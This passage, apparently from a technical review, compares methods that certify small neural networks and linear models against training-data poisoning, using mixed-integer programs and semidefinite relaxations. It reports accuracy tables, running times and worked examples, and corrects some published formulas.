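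A mixed-integer program covers both cases of the second ReLU. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the output is −2x₂, and otherwise it is −(x₁ + x₂). Neither can be positive, so the exact upper bound is 0.

The output bound affects training through the hinge loss. An example with label +1 contributes nothing to the update if its output is above 1. The interval bound of 2 allows such an output, while the other two bounds rule it out. In this network, all three bounds still give the same parameter intervals after the first step, because the adversary can already remove most of the example's effect by setting inputs to 0.

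MIBP-Cert encodes one training step in this way, including the loss, the gradients and the parameter update. The weights are also variables, so the program contains products of unknowns as well as binary switches. The solver minimizes and maximizes each updated parameter, and the resulting bounds are the intervals for the next step. Because the update is part of the program, both occurrences of θ refer to the same number, and in the example of a fitted constant the interval never extends beyond 0.01.

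### Accuracy and running time

Lorenz and colleagues compared the three methods on Two-Moons, using a network with 20 hidden units and 102 parameters. The table gives certified accuracy for different limits on how far the adversary can move each training feature. The running times are averages over the first five epochs at the smallest limit.

| Largest move of each feature | FullCert | Gradient bounds of Sosnin and colleagues | MIBP-Cert |
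|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.9% | 83.8% | 83.3% |
| 0.001 | 82.2% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 0.01 | 71.5% | 69.0% | 81.4% |
| Time per epoch | 0.01 seconds | 0.04 seconds | 19 seconds |

The exact steps make a clear difference only at the largest limit. MIBP-Cert's slightly lower figures at the smaller limits presumably come from differences between training runs, since tighter parameter intervals cannot certify fewer predictions for the same network.

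The paper also reports that MIBP-Cert's results vary much less between random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.06 compared with 3.6 to 11.2 for FullCert. The two methods' figures cannot be in the same units. With 200 test points, accuracy changes in steps of half a percentage point, so an average of 83.3% requires a standard deviation of at least 0.24 points. If MIBP-Cert's figures are fractions, its standard deviation is 5 or 6 points, which is lower than FullCert's only at the largest limit.

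On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, MIBP-Cert certified 94% of test cases when features could move by up to 0.001, compared with FullCert's 83%. At a limit of 0.01, MIBP-Cert certified 51% and FullCert 38%. On two classes of Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, MIBP-Cert certified every test case at a limit of 0.1, while FullCert certified 88%.

A mixed-integer program can also describe alterations that intervals cannot. Lorenz and colleagues used a health survey of 714 older adults in which some respondents had skipped questions and others might have overstated their mental health. They let every skipped answer take any valid value and found that 95.8% of the model's predictions would stay the same. When they instead allowed each mental health rating to be one level worse than reported, the figure was 91.5%. The model was right only 56.3% of the time, so a prediction that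 is guaranteed not to change can still be wrong.

Computation time rises quickly with the size of the network. One epoch took 0.75 seconds with 27 parameters and 27.7 seconds with 152, so a network 5.6 times as large took 37 times as long. More parameters mean more programs to solve, and each program is also harder.

### What is lost between steps

During training, MIBP-Cert relaxes the problem only after each update, when it replaces the set of reachable parameters with a box. Lorenz and colleagues argue that the bounds stay stable because, in a convex problem, every point in the box moves closer to the optimum. But the next box has to enclose all the moved points and can be larger than the previous one.

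Take a least squares regression on three standardized features, each pair with a correlation of 0.8, and let the adversary alter only the responses. With η = 0.1, one step changes the error e₁ in the first coefficient to

0.9e₁ − 0.08(e₂ + e₃).

If each error can be anywhere from −r to r, the worst case is e₁ = r and e₂ = e₃ = −r, which gives 1.06r. The box therefore grows by 6% per step even though every step is solved exactly and training converges for every permitted dataset. With interval arithmetic, it would grow by 26% per step.

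The growth is an artefact of discarding the relations between the coefficients' errors. Errors of r, −r and −r in the three coefficients almost cancel in the model's predictions, so training corrects them slowly, but training would not produce all three at once. A program that covers several steps preserves these relations. In this example, the boxes stop growing once each program covers 14 steps.

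In their 2025 paper, Sosnin and colleagues measured the effect of covering more training steps. They trained a linear classifier with ten parameters on 128 points from a half-moons dataset, in 14 steps, and let the adversary flip one label. The table gives the total width of the ten final parameter intervals. Its columns correspond to different relaxations of the program, which make the binary switches fractional, replace the products of unknowns with McCormick envelopes, or do both.

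| Steps covered by each program | Both relaxed | Switches relaxed | Products relaxed | Neither relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 311.3 | 296.4 | 207.5 | 198.5 |
| 3 | 275.4 | 244.8 | 78.2 | 79.0 |
| 5 | 243.7 | 233.5 | 55.8 | 52.2 |
| 7 | 228.5 | 220.7 | 65.5 | 65.1 |
| All 14 | 207.7 | 201.9 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

Plain interval arithmetic gives a width of 339.7. Solving each step exactly, as MIBP-Cert does, reduces this to 198.5, which is still 13 times the 15.3 obtained by bounding the whole run. Retraining the classifier with each of the 128 labels flipped in turn confirmed that the whole-run intervals are exact, since for every parameter some flip reaches each end of its interval.

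Nearly all of the looseness in the whole-run programs comes from letting the switches take fractional values. Relaxing the switches adds 186.6 to the width, while relaxing the products adds only 1.3. Some switches indicate whether a label is flipped, and others whether a training point has a margin below 1. When the switches are fractional, the adversary can partly flip many labels and reduce the influence of points that the model misclassifies, as in the online classification certificate.

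Longer programs do not always give narrower intervals, because the solver was limited to one hour per program. When the switches stayed binary, the seven-step programs gave wider intervals than the five-step ones. At three steps, the unrelaxed program gave a slightly wider result than its relaxation, which could not have happened if the solver had finished. The whole-run program finished in 54 minutes, but the five-step programs took 15 hours in total. One likely reason is that the whole run starts from known parameters, while each later program starts from a box.

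### One program for the whole run

Even exact parameter intervals leave the bound somewhat loose, because the box they form includes models that no flip produces. Sosnin and colleagues remove this looseness in their program of February 2026 by including the test predictions as well. The program's variables are the altered data, the parameters after every step and the predicted class of each test point, and it maximizes the number of test errors. The optimum is then the true worst case for that training run.

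Two formulas in the paper need correcting. The printed gradient of the hinge loss is zero for every example of one class, so those examples would never affect training. The printed formula for test error counts correct predictions instead of wrong ones.

The program is hardest to solve when the adversary can replace rows with arbitrary points. Any of the N training rows could then be anywhere in the permitted domain, so every row's activations and gradients are given wide ranges, even though at most n rows change. The big-M constraints that depend on those ranges are therefore loose.

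The auxiliary-variable formulation keeps clean and replaced rows apart. Every original row passes through the network with its true features and produces a gradient gᵢ with a fairly narrow range. In addition, n new rows can take any permitted values and produce gradients g̃ⱼ with wide ranges. A binary variable sᵢ equals 1 if the adversary removes row i, and tᵢⱼ equals 1 if new row j takes its place, with Σⱼtᵢⱼ = sᵢ. The sum of gradients in each update becomes

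Σᵢ [(1 − sᵢ)gᵢ + Σⱼ tᵢⱼg̃ⱼ].

In an experiment with 80 Iris flowers and n = 8, this formulation needed the wide ranges for only eight rows but added 640 binary variables. It tightened the bounds on the test outputs and helped the solver's upper bound fall faster, but it did little to help the solver find better attacks.

Sosnin and colleagues sped up the search for attacks with a separate procedure that takes the best attack so far, replaces a few of its poisoned rows with clean ones, and retrains many versions of the model in parallel. The procedure doesn't need to try out parameter values, because the final model depends only on the altered data.

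They also tighten the ranges of the test outputs before the main solve. They add one artificial input that can be any weighted average of the test inputs, and find the lowest and highest output it can produce. These two values bound the outputs for all the test points. Bounding each of the N_test points separately would take 2N_test programs, each about as hard as the original problem.

### Results of the whole-run program

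The experiments used only linear models, although the program can also describe neural networks. For Halfmoons, a dataset of 100 training points in two interlocking half circles, the learner expanded the two features into nine polynomial ones. Within an hour, the solver could prove its solution optimal only when the adversary could flip fewer than six labels. For larger budgets it still gave a valid certificate, but with a gap between the best attack it found and the bound.

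Exhaustive retraining alone can settle some of these cases. There are about 4.1 million ways to flip up to four of 100 labels, and Sosnin and colleagues note that their search procedure can prove optimality by trying them all for budgets of up to about four flips. Allowing a fifth flip adds 75 million combinations. Branching may therefore have extended the exact results on this dataset by only one flip.

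On a diabetes regression dataset, the solver found the optimal attack for an adversary who can shift 50 of the 320 responses by up to 0.5 and wants a high training loss throughout the run. The attack makes the loss oscillate from step to step by exploiting the order in which the learner sees the rows. A certificate based only on the final optimum would not capture this.

Networks need far more switches than linear models do. A network with 20 hidden units, trained for ten steps on batches of 100 rows, has 20,000 switches for its hidden units alone. MIBP-Cert can handle a network of this size because each of its programs covers a single step.

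The earlier methods certified an accuracy of 0% in all of these experiments. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the datasets being smaller than the ones used to test those methods. In a small batch, each poisoned row has a large share of the average gradient.

### Why the relaxation is at least as tight as the interval bounds

Sosnin and colleagues argue that the certificate from an unfinished solve is never looser than the one from the corresponding interval method, even before any branching. The program's big-M constants and variable ranges come from that method, so every solution of the relaxed program keeps its parameters and test outputs within the same intervals. Each solution must also satisfy the constraints that connect these quantities, so the maximum over the solutions cannot be higher than the maximum over the intervals alone.

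The argument needs one more step for the number of test errors. Suppose the intervals put the output for a test point of class 1 between 1 and 3, so the interval method certifies the prediction. In the relaxed program, the switch for the predicted class can still be as low as 1/3, which counts as two-thirds of an error. Restoring the guarantee requires fixing the switch at 1 whenever the interval already determines the class. Solvers often make such simplifications before branching.

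The guarantee also depends on how the starting intervals are computed. In the half-moons table, relaxing both the switches and the products of the whole-run program gives a width of 207.7, wider than the 198.5 from exact single steps. A relaxed whole-run program that starts from plain intervals can therefore be looser than MIBP-Cert. Starting from MIBP-Cert's intervals would prevent this, but they would have to be computed first.

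### Semidefinite relaxations of a trained network

Researchers who study attacks on test inputs have used SDPs to get tighter bounds without branching. The network's weights are then fixed, and only the input varies. The relaxation, which Raghunathan and colleagues proposed in 2018, describes the ReLU z = max(0, u) by three inequalities:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ u and z(z − u) ≤ 0.

The last constraint forces z to equal 0 or u. Lifting replaces the products z² and zu with entries of a matrix, and dropping the rank condition leaves an SDP. As in the three-label example, numbers become vectors, so the relaxed problem allows directions that the real network does not have.

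For the small network from MIBP-Cert, this relaxation gives an upper bound of 4/√3 − 2 ≈ 0.31 on the output if the input ranges are written as x₁² ≤ 2x₁ and x₂² ≤ 2x₂. This is closer to the exact value of 0 than the linear relaxation's bound of 1.

Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, works out when the SDP is exact for a modified attack problem. The attacker wants the smallest change to an input x̂ that brings the output f(x) of the hidden layers within a distance ρ of a target ẑ:

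minimize ‖x − x̂‖ subject to ‖f(x) − ẑ‖ ≤ ρ.

This is a minimization, so the SDP gives a lower bound. For one hidden layer, with f(x) = max(0, Wx), Zhang proves that the SDP is exact in two cases. In the first, the original input already meets the constraint, so no change is needed. The second requires

ρ < ẑ_min / (2(1 + κ)) and ‖Wx̂ − ẑ‖_∞ < ẑ_min² / (2ρκ),

where ẑ_min is the smallest entry of the target, ‖·‖_∞ is the largest absolute entry of a vector, and κ = ‖W‖²‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖_∞ measures how close the rows of W are to being linearly dependent. Every hidden unit must therefore have a positive target, with a tolerance that is small by comparison. The inverse of WWᵀ exists only if the layer has no more units than inputs, so the second case excludes many common networks.

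For a single unit with x̂ = −1 and ẑ = 1, the exact solution is to raise x to 1 − ρ, a change of 2 − ρ. The SDP is exact if ρ < 1/2 or ρ ≥ 1, and loose in between. At ρ = 0.8, the smallest change is 1.2, but the SDP only certifies that it is at least 1.04. The relaxed solution makes a smaller change by moving partly in a direction that does not exist for a single number.

### Why deeper networks are looser

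Applying a ReLU twice has the same effect as applying it once, so adding a second ReLU to this unit does not change the attack problem. Zhang uses this case to explain why the SDP becomes looser with depth. With one layer, the vector representing the unit's output must lie in a ball around the target, and the point in the ball that minimizes the attack objective is directly in line with the input. With two layers, the vector for the first layer's output only has to lie in a region bounded by a hyperbola, which curves away more slowly and often contains a point off to the side with a lower objective value.

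At ρ = 0.4, for example, the SDP for one ReLU gives the exact answer of 1.6. With the redundant second ReLU, its lower bound falls to 1.43.

Experiments on MNIST images showed the same pattern. For a convolutional network, the SDP was exact in every test with a suitable ρ when it covered only the first layer, but never when it covered two or more layers.

These results do not carry over directly to the usual attack problem, in which the attacker only wants another class to score higher than the correct one. The usual problem is the limit of the modified problem as both ρ and the distance to the target grow without bound, and Zhang finds that the SDP is often loose in this limit, even for shallow networks. In an experiment on a network with one hidden layer, the relaxed solutions still led to working attacks that were close to optimal.

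### SDPs for training

SDPs already bound training in simpler settings. For example, the online certificates of Bose and colleagues apply an SDP to the gradient updates of a linear model. The five methods in this section that certify training runs instead use intervals, linear bounds and mixed-integer programs.

Lifting would handle the products of unknown weights and activations without McCormick envelopes, because each product is an entry of the lifted matrix. But these products caused little of the looseness in the half-moons experiment, so an SDP would have to improve mainly on the fractional switches. SDP bounds for trained networks suggest that this improvement would shrink with depth, and a training run is much deeper than the network it trains, because every step adds a forward pass and a backward pass.

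The size of the matrix is another obstacle. Zhang needed 5 to 20 minutes to solve each SDP for a network with 150 hidden units and a single input. One training step of the Two-Moons network involves 2,000 hidden activations, 20 for each of 100 rows, not counting gradients. Bounding all 102 parameters after that step would take 204 SDPs.
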